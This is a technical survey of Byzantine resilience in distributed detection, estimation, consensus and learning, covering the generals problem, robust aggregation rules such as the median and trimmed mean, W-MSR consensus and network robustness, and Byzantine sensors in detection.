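# Byzantine Resilience in Distributed Detection, Estimation, Consensus and Learning

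## Byzantine faults and why averaging fails

Byzantine resilience is the ability of a system of separate machines to produce a sound result even when some of them send wrong or hostile messages. Computer scientists began studying the problem around 1980, for computers that had to keep working when a part failed. Researchers in signal processing, control and machine learning encountered it later, because they also combine reports from many sources that nobody can fully check. Each source, called a node, is a sensor, machine or agent that holds data and sends messages.

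### Four tasks and two layouts

Most of the work concerns four tasks. Detection means deciding between hypotheses. For example, several radios may be allowed to use a television channel only while nobody broadcasts on it. Each radio measures the signal and reports "busy" or "free", and the reports must be combined into one verdict. Estimation means working out an unknown quantity, such as the level of air pollution in a city, from instruments that each measure it with some error. Consensus means getting the nodes to agree on a common value. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the example of processors that must periodically resynchronize their internal clocks. Learning means fitting a model to data spread across many machines. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) gives the example of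 Google's Federated Learning, in which phones help train a shared model while their owners' data stay on the phones. A phone typically sends a gradient, the vector that describes how the model's error changes with each of its parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

These systems come in two layouts. In a server-based layout, every node reports to one central machine, which the analysis assumes is trustworthy. This machine is called a fusion centre in detection and a parameter server in machine learning. In a peer-to-peer layout, nodes exchange messages with their neighbours in a network, without a central machine. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, argue for doing without a server because messages pile up at the server and its failure can bring down the whole system.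 A server is also often too expensive for fleets of self-driving cars or swarms of robots.

Researchers use the usual names for the two layouts inconsistently. Yang and colleagues call server-based algorithms "distributed" and peer-to-peer ones "decentralized", and warn that other authors reverse the words or treat them as synonyms. Chen and colleagues apply "decentralized systems" to a federated-style setup, while *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) uses "distributed" in its title for a system with no trustworthy server. The terms "server-based" and "peer-to-peer", which Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) use in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, avoid the confusion.

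### The Byzantine Generals Problem

The mildest fault in this literature is the crash, in which a node works correctly until it goes silent. A Byzantine node, by contrast, can send anything, collude with other Byzantine nodes and send different messages to different nodes. This behavior need not be malicious. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a failing input unit that puts a borderline signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

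An honest node is one that follows the protocol. Let n be the number of nodes and f the largest number of Byzantine nodes the designer allows for, chosen in advance. When exactly f nodes are Byzantine, h = n − f nodes are honest. Nobody knows which nodes are Byzantine.

The name "Byzantine fault" comes from a story Lamport wrote about generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger. He used a story because he thought the problem deserved attention and had noticed that stories attract it. The generals were originally Albanian, but he made them Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

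In the formal version of the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if he is loyal. With three generals and one traitor, no method meets both conditions. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2, and he must attack because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. The two loyal lieutenants therefore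 act on different orders, which violates the first condition.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this kind of informal reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues gives the rigorous proof, which covers any number of message rounds, even infinitely many.

The impossibility result for three generals extends to n generals. Suppose some method let 3f or fewer generals tolerate f traitors. Three new generals could then each simulate a camp of at most f of those generals. A single traitor among the three would account for at most f simulated traitors, which the method tolerates, so the three generals could solve a problem already shown to be impossible. Therefore n must be at least 3f + 1, meaning that more than two thirds of the nodes must be honest. According to Lamport's later note on *Reaching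 Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. He also reports hearing from a former Boeing engineer that the company's passenger-plane designers took the result into account from 1986, while its military and space-station teams still did not understand the problem in the early 1990s.

Four generals can reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal and sent v, a loyal lieutenant has v from the commander, v from the other loyal lieutenant and an arbitrary value from the traitor, so the majority is v. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they received, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. Handling f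 traitors this way takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), which is one reason researchers later looked for methods that send fewer messages.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower the bound. Suppose the order is a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would send 1:00 for attack and 2:00 for retreat. A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Since three generals cannot solve the exact problem with one traitor, they cannot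 solve the approximate one either.

Signatures change the bound because much of a traitor's power lies in misquoting others. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a false "retreat", and a commander who signs two different orders exposes himself. Lamport and colleagues prove that one commander's order then gets through consistently however many traitors there are. The gain is smaller when every node starts with its own value and the honest nodes must keep any value they all share. For that problem, in networks where messages arrive on time, *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a limit of f < n/3 without signatures and f < n/2 with them. To see why agreement fails at one half, suppose half the nodes start with 0, the other half start with 1, and all of them behave correctly. The first half cannot rule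 out that the second half is Byzantine and that all the honest nodes started with 0, so it must keep 0. The second half must keep 1 for the same reason, so the two halves disagree.

### One half with a trusted server

With a trusted server, Byzantine nodes cannot send different values to different nodes, because the server is the only recipient and, in the basic case, each node sends it one message. They can still send false values, so the limit on the fraction of Byzantine nodes is again one half.

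Liu and colleagues prove this with two nodes, one of them Byzantine. Suppose node 1 reports 10, node 2 reports 20, and the server must output a value within 4 of the honest one. If node 1 is honest, the output must lie between 6 and 14. If node 2 is honest, it must lie between 16 and 24. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a deterministic rule gives the same output, which cannot lie in both intervals. A random choice does little better, since in at least one of the cases it is wrong at least half the time. A larger tolerance doesn't help either, because the Byzantine node can always report a value more than twice the tolerance away from the honest one. The same argument applies to more nodes if half report 10 and half report 20.

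Liu and colleagues state the result for a more general problem. Each node holds a cost function, such as the cost of travelling from its position to any given meeting place, and the server looks for the place that minimises the honest nodes' total cost. Statisticians have long had the same rule of thumb, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) quotes as "when more than half data are bad, one cannot learn from good ones".

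The proof assumes that the server has no information besides the reports. Yang and colleagues list one training method, Zeno, that needs only one honest node, but its server can compare the reports with an independent estimate of the true gradient. Detection from sensors has its own thresholds, some above one half. The limit can also be exceeded in a single round, because a server that samples only some of the nodes may draw a Byzantine majority even when the whole population does not have one. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that no rule using only that round's messages can then reliably separate false updates from honest ones.

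### How one node controls an average

One half is the upper limit on the fraction of Byzantine nodes a server can tolerate, but a single Byzantine node can control a plain average. Suppose three honest nodes report 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, and the operator of a fourth, Byzantine node wants the average of all four reports to be −5. The four reports must then add up to −20, and the honest ones add up to 6, so the fourth node sends −26. In general it sends nt − s, where n is the number of nodes, t is the target average and s is the sum of the honest reports. Yang and colleagues give the same formula for gradients, with vectors in place of numbers.

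Averaging also fails with unequal weights. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard et al., 2017) shows that a single Byzantine node can control the output of any rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with fixed non-zero weights. If node n is Byzantine, it can make the output any vector U by sending (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to identify the Byzantine node.

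To make the average exactly −5, the attacker must know the other reports, and the standard threat model assumes it does. An attacker without that knowledge can still move the average as far as it likes by reporting a large enough number. However, a report of −26 looks odd beside 1, 2 and 3, and the false value needed to shift the average by a given amount grows with the number of nodes, which, as Yang and colleagues remark, makes it easier to notice.

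### Median and trimmed mean

The median and the trimmed mean are old statistical rules that exploit that oddness. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the midpoint of the two middle values when their number is even. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f, so it needs n > 2f. On the reports −26, 1, 2 and 3 with f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −26 and 3 and returns 1.5, which is also the median, while the mean of the honest reports is 2.

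With five nodes the rules come apart. Let the four honest nodes report 1, 2, 6 and 7, whose mean is 4, and let the fifth send one of three values:

| Byzantine report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −26 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1000 | 203.2 | 6 | 5 |

Whatever the fifth node sends, the median stays between 2 and 6 and the trimmed mean between 3 and 5. Any report above the largest honest value is Byzantine, so there are at most f such reports, and dropping the f largest reports removes them all. Likewise, dropping the f smallest removes every report below the smallest honest value. Every remaining value therefore lies within the honest range, even if a Byzantine node sent it.

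A rule's breakdown point is the share of bad values at which it loses all guarantees. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives 1/n for the mean, the lowest possible value, and (k + 1)/n for a trimmed mean that drops k values at each end. The median's breakdown point is one half, and *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* notes that no rule whose answer shifts by the same amount as the data can do better. This restriction excludes useless rules such as always answering 0, which never breaks down.

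All of this assumes that one machine receives a single list of reports. With honest values 1, 2 and 3 and f = 1 as before, but no server, the Byzantine node can send 0 to the first honest node and 10 to the second. The first node then has 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a trimmed mean of 1.5, and the second has 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a trimmed mean of 2.5. The two nodes get different results, though both are within the honest range.

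Liu and colleagues point out that if f < n/3 and every pair of nodes has a direct link, the nodes can use a solution to the generals' problem to give everyone the same list, and each node can then apply the server's rule to it. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proposes that nodes sign their contributions instead. Two different signed values from one node in the same round are then a proof of misconduct that anyone can check, and every honest node permanently excludes that node. In a prototype with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, the honest nodes computed byte-identical results. The method guarantees that the results match, but their accuracy still depends on the screening rule.

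### Collect, screen, combine

The remedy in these examples has three steps:

1. Collect: the server, or each node for itself, gathers the reports.
2. Screen: it removes or limits those that look extreme.
3. Combine: it turns what is left into one value, usually by averaging.

An aggregation rule is a function that turns n received values or vectors into one. Many such rules, including the median, screen and combine in a single operation. Yang and colleagues call screening the central idea behind Byzantine-resilient training through a server, and describe much the same step at each node in consensus. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues named the median as a natural choice for the "majority" their lieutenants compute. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies the median and related robust rules to the scores that possibly malicious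 evaluators give to language-model outputs.

The hypothesis that detection, estimation, consensus and learning all rest on this one procedure needs checking task by task, because it could fail in several ways. A report of "busy" or "free" has no extreme values to trim. Vectors have no natural order from smallest to largest, so "extreme" needs a new definition before anything can be screened. Many estimation methods try to identify the faulty sensors instead of limiting the influence of their reports. Screening also discards honest values, such as the 7 in the first row of the table, and the more good reason honest nodes have to differ, the more damage this does.

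## Agreeing on one number without a server

Nodes without a server can reach a common number by averaging with their neighbours again and again. In linear consensus, the standard method, each node starts with a number and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and those its neighbours send:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is node i's number in round t, and the sum covers node i and its neighbours. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and stay above a fixed positive minimum. A node with d neighbours can give each of the d + 1 numbers the weight 1/(d + 1). If every node follows the rule and the links stay the same, the numbers approach a common value exactly when at least one node can reach all the others along the links. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) review this result in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*.

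A single node can defeat this method by repeating a constant. Suppose four nodes are all linked to each other. Three are honest and start with 0, 4 and 8, and the fourth sends 100 in every round. The honest nodes all move to 28, the average of the four numbers, then to 46, then to 59.5. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so they end up agreeing on 100. A less extreme constant also works, and a node that repeats 9 brings the others to 9. In a flock of robots, one such member could pull the rest in any direction.

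### Approximate agreement

A remedy dates from 1986, when Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, restated the generals' problem for real numbers. They had clock synchronization and sensor readings in mind. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, as small as desired, and the method must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all honest nodes eventually stop, with outputs within ε of one another.
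- Validity: every honest output lies within the range of the honest starting numbers.

The method assumes that every node can message every other and that messages arrive on time. In each round, a node sends its number to all nodes and collects n numbers, including its own, filling in a default value for any that fail to arrive. It drops the f smallest and the f largest, then sorts the rest. It takes the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after it, and uses their average as its number for the next round.

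The skipping gives a provable convergence rate. Honest nodes send everyone the same number, so the lists of two honest nodes differ in at most f entries, and trimming does not increase that difference. The first number one node selects therefore cannot exceed the second number the other selects, and so on up the two lists. If the selected numbers are paired in order, first with first and second with second, the gaps within the pairs do not overlap. All the gaps lie inside the honest range, so their total length is at most the honest spread, the distance between the highest and lowest honest numbers. If each node selects c numbers, the two averages therefore differ by at most the spread divided by c. The value of c is ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1, which is at least 2 when n ≥ 3f + 1, so the spread at least halves in each round. With 31 nodes and f = 3, c is 9 and the spread shrinks to a ninth or less.

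Dolev and colleagues also prove that no rule of this general form can guarantee faster shrinkage in a single round if it always stays within the honest range. They do not show that Byzantine nodes can force the worst case in every round.

Each node uses the spread of its first list to calculate how many rounds to run before stopping. A Byzantine node can inflate that spread, but the number of rounds grows only with the spread's logarithm. With four nodes, honest numbers from 0 to 8 and a tolerance of 0.1, seven rounds are enough. If the Byzantine node reports 100, this rises to ten rounds, and if it reports one million, to 24.

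The requirement n ≥ 3f + 1 is the same as for the generals. The nodes could agree exactly by solving the generals' problem to give every node the same list, but Dolev and colleagues prefer repeated averaging because it is simpler and can finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds. Averaging also tolerates more faults over time, since the limit of f applies only to the nodes faulty at any one moment, and a node that recovers can rejoin.

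### Trimming around a node's own number

Few large networks link every pair of nodes. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore designed a rule for nodes that know only their own neighbours, called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). In each round, every honest node does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. Among those larger than its own, it drops the f largest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with those smaller than its own.
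3. It averages the remaining numbers with its own, using positive weights that add up to 1.

Each node collects, screens and combines numbers as a server would, with two differences. Unlike a server, a node has a number of its own that is certain to be honest, and it uses that number as the reference point for deciding which others look extreme. The nodes also screen different lists and so get different results, which means they must repeat the procedure until their results converge, whereas a server needs to produce only one result.

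With f = 1 in the four-node example, the node holding 0 drops 100 and averages 0, 4 and 8 to get 4. The nodes holding 4 and 8 each drop 100 from above and 0 from below, then average 4 and 8 to get 6. In the next round, the first node, now at 4, drops 100 and averages 4, 6 and 6, while the other two stay at 6.

| Round | Linear consensus | W-MSR, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 8 |
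| 1 | 28, 28, 28 | 4, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 46, 46, 46 | 5.33, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 59.5, 59.5, 59.5 | 5.78, 6, 6 |
| Limit | 100 | 6 |

Two properties hold here whatever the fourth node sends, even if it tells each neighbour something different.

The honest numbers never leave the honest range, for the same reason that a trimmed mean stays inside it. A node has at most f Byzantine neighbours, so step 2 removes every number outside that range. This holds for any network shape.

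The honest spread also shrinks by at least a third each round. If the three honest numbers are a ≤ b ≤ c, the node holding a drops at most one larger number, so it keeps b (or a number equal to it). The node holding c drops at most one smaller number, so it also keeps b, and the node holding b keeps its own number. Each honest node therefore averages two or three numbers between a and c, one of which is b. The result lies between (2a + b)/3 and (b + 2c)/3, so the new spread is at most two thirds of the old one.

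### Why the true average is lost

The honest nodes agree on 6, but the average of their starting numbers is 4. The nodes holding 4 and 8 each dropped an honest 0, because the rule removes a number on each side even when the only false one is above. If the fourth node had repeated −100 instead, the honest nodes would have agreed on 2.

A less obvious lie does slightly more damage. If the fourth node repeats 8, the honest node that already holds 8 keeps the false report because it is not larger than its own number, and the honest nodes converge to 6⅓. The shrinking argument still limits the damage. After one round, all honest numbers are between 1⅓ and 6⅔, so the final result must be too. Once the honest nodes agree, the fourth node has no influence, because any different number it sends is the only one above or below theirs and they all drop it. LeBlanc and colleagues give a less favourable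 account of a simulated network of 14 nodes, saying that a misbehaving node could still steer the rest to any value within the honest range.

No better rule could have recovered the honest average of 4. Suppose the fourth node follows the protocol but starts from a false 100. The honest nodes would see the same messages if 100 were an honest number and the node holding 0 had lied about its start, in which case the honest average would be 37⅓. A rule cannot return different answers for the same messages. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) aims for the true average by detecting misbehaviour and compensating for it instead of trimming. Detection can expose a node that departs from the update rule but, for the reason above, not one that only lies about its starting number.

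How much this matters depends on the task. If many sensors measure the same quantity and the honest readings are close together, any number in their range is a reasonable estimate. LeBlanc and colleagues make a similar case for nodes that each prefer a different value of a shared setting. A compromise within the range of their preferences has a bounded error, but an attacker who could push the result outside that range could make the error arbitrarily large.

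### Well-connected networks that fail

In a network with missing links, the honest nodes' values stay within their initial range but may never converge. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two groups of n/2 nodes, where each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to exactly one partner in the other. If every node is honest and runs W-MSR with f = 1, and one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each node receives only one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the two groups never agree.

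This network looks strong by the usual measure, connectivity, which is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split it. Here that number is n/2. High connectivity means many separate paths between nodes, which helps when nodes relay messages over several steps and know the layout of the whole network. In that case, if every node must send the same message to all its neighbours, a connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough to overcome f misbehaving nodes. A node running W-MSR receives values only from its direct neighbours, so separate paths do not help it unless enough of them end at the same node. LeBlanc and colleagues generalise the example by giving each node f links to the other group, which raises the connectivity to n/2 + f − 1 but still leaves the network unable to agree.

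A measure called robustness replaces connectivity. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two-group network is only 1-robust. If a single node had f + 1 neighbours in the other group, it would have kept at least one of their numbers and begun to change its own, and the rest of its group would eventually have followed.

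The same idea proves in general that the spread vanishes. The highest honest number never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the two limits differ. Then the nodes near the upper limit and the nodes near the lower one form two disjoint groups. If an honest node in either group has f + 1 neighbours outside that group, it keeps at least one of their numbers, so its own number moves away from the limit by at least a fixed amount and it leaves the group. LeBlanc and colleagues choose the margins that define "near" so that no honest node re-enters, and after at most as many rounds as there are honest nodes, one group has no honest members left. Then either the highest honest number is below its limit or the lowest is above its limit, which is impossible, so the two limits must be equal.

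The proof needs an *honest* node with enough neighbours outside its group, but attackers can choose their positions. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, illustrate the difference between random faults and attacks with a network that depends on one node to stay connected. A random fault hits that node with probability 1/n, but an attacker picks it deliberately. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network in which only two nodes have three neighbours outside their groups. If both are attackers and never change their numbers, W-MSR with f = 2 fails to reach agreement.

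A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of nodes, either every node in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s nodes across the two groups do. With s = 1, this is the same as r-robustness.

### Malicious and Byzantine attackers

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish Byzantine nodes, which can send different numbers to different neighbours, from malicious nodes, which must send the same number to all their neighbours, as in radio broadcast. They also distinguish a limit of f attackers in the whole network from a limit of f among each honest node's neighbours. The second limit allows more attackers overall.

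| Attackers | Condition for W-MSR to reach agreement |
|---|---|
| At most f malicious in total | The network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |
| At most f malicious neighbours per honest node | The network is (2f + 1)-robust (sufficient); it must at least be (f + 1)-robust |
| At most f Byzantine, in total or per honest node's neighbours | The honest nodes and the links among them form an (f + 1)-robust network (necessary and sufficient) |

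A three-node example shows why it matters whether a faulty node can send different values to different neighbors. Suppose two honest nodes hold 0 and 8, with f = 1. If the third node is malicious and sends 100 to both, the node holding 0 drops 100, keeps 8 and moves to 4, and the pair converges to 8. If the third node is Byzantine, it can send −100 to the node holding 0 and 100 to the node holding 8. The node holding 0 then drops −100 and 8, the node holding 8 drops 100 and 0, and neither ever moves. LeBlanc and colleagues use the same attack to prove that the Byzantine condition is necessary. The Byzantine nodes send low numbers to the low group and high numbers to the high group, so neither group moves toward the other.

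These conditions reproduce the one-third and one-half limits. A network of n nodes is at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and it reaches this maximum when every pair of nodes is linked. Against Byzantine attackers, the n − f honest nodes must form an (f + 1)-robust network, which requires n ≥ 3f + 1, as in the generals' problem. Against malicious attackers, n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough, as with a trusted server.

The designer can't know in advance which nodes will be honest, so they must check the Byzantine condition on the honest nodes for every possible placement of the attackers. A simpler but stricter test is whether the whole network is (2f + 1)-robust, which guarantees that the honest part is (f + 1)-robust. This test can reject networks that work, such as the complete network of four nodes from the example. That network is 2-robust but not 3-robust, yet it tolerates one Byzantine node because its three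 honest nodes form a 2-robust network.

When each node can have up to f malicious neighbours, the necessary and sufficient conditions in the table differ. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2f-robustness is not sufficient in general, so the (2f + 1)-robustness condition cannot be relaxed to it. In their counterexample, one node hears from 2f neighbours, f of which are attackers that keep repeating the node's own low starting number. The other f neighbours send higher numbers, which the node discards in every round. Another node is held at a high number in the same way, so the two never agree.

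Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) independently studied networks in which a link may carry messages one way only. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* proves a necessary and sufficient condition for repeated averaging to succeed against f Byzantine nodes in total. LeBlanc and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to the one in the third row of the table, and extend it to a limit of f per neighbourhood. The two groups reached the same condition by different proofs, which suggests that robustness is what local averaging needs and not just an artefact of W-MSR. Part II of the paper (2012) adds an equivalent condition that Vaidya and colleagues consider more intuitive.

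### Checking and building robust networks

Applying the definition directly means checking every pair of disjoint groups. A network of 14 nodes has more than two million such pairs, and the number roughly triples with each added node. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every network. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the question into an optimization problem for standard solvers. According to Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, exact methods still scale poorly, and the faster approximations either lack guarantees or assume a particular kind of network.

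It is easier to build a network whose robustness is known from the start. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust when a new node joins and listens to any r + s − 1 or more existing nodes. To tolerate one malicious node, a designer can start with four fully linked nodes and connect each new node to any three existing ones. In *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, Usevitch and Panagou (2017) arrange the nodes in a ring and let each one listen to the k nodes before it. This network is at least ⌈k/2⌉-robust however large it grows, so k = 5 is enough to tolerate one attacker in each neighbourhood.

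Random networks are also less troublesome than the two-group example suggests. Zhang and colleagues show that if each possible link exists independently with probability p, then as the number of nodes n grows, r-robustness appears at the same threshold as a connectivity of r, near p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n. For 1,000 nodes and r = 3, this is about 1.1%, or roughly 11 links per node, though the theorem concerns the limit of large n.

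The honest nodes still agree when links change between rounds, if the network is robust at least once in every window of a fixed number of rounds. In the 14-node simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links at random in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest nodes still agreed, but more slowly.

### Messages without a time limit

All of this assumes that messages arrive on time. If they can take arbitrarily long, a node cannot tell a silent Byzantine node from a slow honest one, and no deterministic method can guarantee exact agreement if even one node is faulty. Approximate agreement remains possible. In the version by Dolev and colleagues, each node waits for n − f numbers, since f nodes may never send any. Two honest nodes can then hold lists that differ in 2f places, f because of Byzantine messages and f because each received numbers from honest nodes that the other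 missed. After trimming its list, each node therefore selects every 2f-th number, and the method needs n ≥ 5f + 1 to halve the spread in each round.

LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2012), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks*, study a similar local rule for networks with missing links and no synchronized rounds. The attackers can collude, but each must send the same message to all its neighbours. *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017) covers agents that have both a position and a velocity, and gives robustness conditions for delays up to a known limit.

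### Getting by with fewer links

Robust networks need many links, which is a problem for robots with short-range radios or sensors on batteries. Lee and Panagou derive the minimum number of links a network of n nodes needs to reach the maximum robustness, ⌈n/2⌉, and construct networks that meet this minimum. When n is odd, any such network must contain ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 nodes with links between every pair, so a seven-node network needs a fully linked core of five.

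They do the same for (⌈n/2⌉, ⌈n/2⌉)-robustness, which tolerates ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 malicious nodes, the most that W-MSR can handle. Few links can be left out in this case, because an earlier bound by LeBlanc and colleagues implies that each node must have at least n − 2 neighbours if n is even, and n − 1 (every other node) if n is odd. For plain ⌈n/2⌉-robustness, a node needs at least ⌈n/2⌉ neighbours, so many more links can be left out.

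Relaying messages can make up for missing links. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022), nodes forward each other's numbers over up to l steps. Dropping the f largest and f smallest numbers no longer works, because one malicious relay can falsify its own number and all those it forwards. Each message therefore carries a record of its path, and a node drops the most extreme numbers that f nodes on those paths could have produced. For example, three suspiciously high numbers that all passed through the same relay count only once toward f. Some networks that are too sparse for W-MSR become robust in this multi-hop sense without new links. The method adds traffic and requires each node to know the layout of the network up to l steps away.

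Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) abandon trimming in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* because, they argue, it wastes honest information and needs many redundant links. Each node instead sends its current number along with the numbers it received in the previous round, so that its neighbours can recompute its update and detect any departure from the rule. The nodes cut off any Byzantine node they detect and choose new neighbours from a list of candidates. A node can then listen to as few as one neighbour at a time, but the method still needs redundancy in the candidate links, which must form an (f + 1)-robust network at the start. Gao and colleagues also assume that no attack takes place at the initial moment. This rules out a false starting number, the only lie that recomputing updates cannot reveal.

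## Detection from sensor reports, some of them false

In detection, the network must answer a yes-or-no question, rather than agree on a number as the nodes in the last section did. In the classic form, each sensor also sends only a yes or a no, to save battery and bandwidth.

Suppose a group of sensors listens for a television signal. Under hypothesis H₀ there is no signal, and under H₁ there is one. Each sensor divides the likelihood of its reading under H₁ by its likelihood under H₀, and reports "yes" if the ratio is above a set threshold. Noise makes some reports wrong even when every sensor is honest. The detection rate P_d is the chance of a "yes" when the signal is present, and the false alarm rate P_f is the chance of a "yes" when it is absent.

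The fusion centre then needs a rule for combining the bits. If the sensors are identical and their errors independent, only the number of "yes" reports matters, and the best rule is K-out-of-n, under which the centre declares the event if at least K of the n sensors report "yes". Setting K = 1 misses few events but raises many false alarms. Increasing K reduces false alarms but misses more events, up to K = n, with the majority rule in between.

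The best K depends on the design criterion. In the Bayesian version, the prior probability of each hypothesis is known, and the designer picks the K that gives the fewest errors overall. The Neyman–Pearson version needs no priors. The designer caps the false alarm rate and picks the K that gives the fewest missed events within that cap.

### When the reports stop carrying information

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, assume that each sensor is Byzantine with probability α. A Byzantine sensor takes a reading and reaches a decision like any other. It then turns a "no" into a "yes" with probability P₁₀, and a "yes" into a "no" with probability P₀₁. The centre knows α but not which sensors are Byzantine. Its rates of "yes" reports are

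with the event: π₁ = P_d − α[P₀₁P_d − P₁₀(1 − P_d)]

without it: π₀ = P_f − α[P₀₁P_f − P₁₀(1 − P_f)]

Subtracting the second from the first gives

π₁ − π₀ = (P_d − P_f)[1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)]

The gap is zero when α = 1/(P₁₀ + P₀₁). Since the reports are independent, equal rates make any list of reports as likely with the event as without it. The centre is then blind, meaning that no rule can do better than guessing from the prior probabilities. Neither flipping probability can exceed 1, so the smallest α that blinds the centre is one half, when the attacker flips every bit from the sensors it controls.

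The table shows how Byzantine sensors that always flip their reports affect detection when sensors have P_d = 0.8 and P_f = 0.2. The last column is the error rate of a majority vote among 11 sensors.

| Byzantine share | "Yes" rate with event | "Yes" rate without | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 4.1% |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
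| 70% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 80% |

When fewer than half the sensors are Byzantine, adding sensors can make up for the damage. With 30% Byzantine, a majority vote among 101 sensors is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the Neyman–Pearson version, the chance of missing an event falls exponentially with the number of sensors. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the reports look under the two hypotheses. It drops from 0.83 per sensor to 0.12 when 30% of the sensors flip their reports, so the centre needs about seven times as many sensors for the same performance. For the Bayesian version, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) use the corresponding measure, Chernoff information, in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*. By that measure, the factor is about seven and a half. They prove that always flipping does the most damage whenever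 α is below one half.

In the last row of the table, 70% of the sensors flip every bit. A centre that knew this could declare the event when few sensors report "yes", and would again be wrong only 20% of the time. But the attacker can prevent this by flipping less often. With P₁₀ = P₀₁ = 5/7, the sum P₁₀ + P₀₁ is 10/7. Its inverse is 0.7, the fraction of sensors that are compromised, so the centre is blind.

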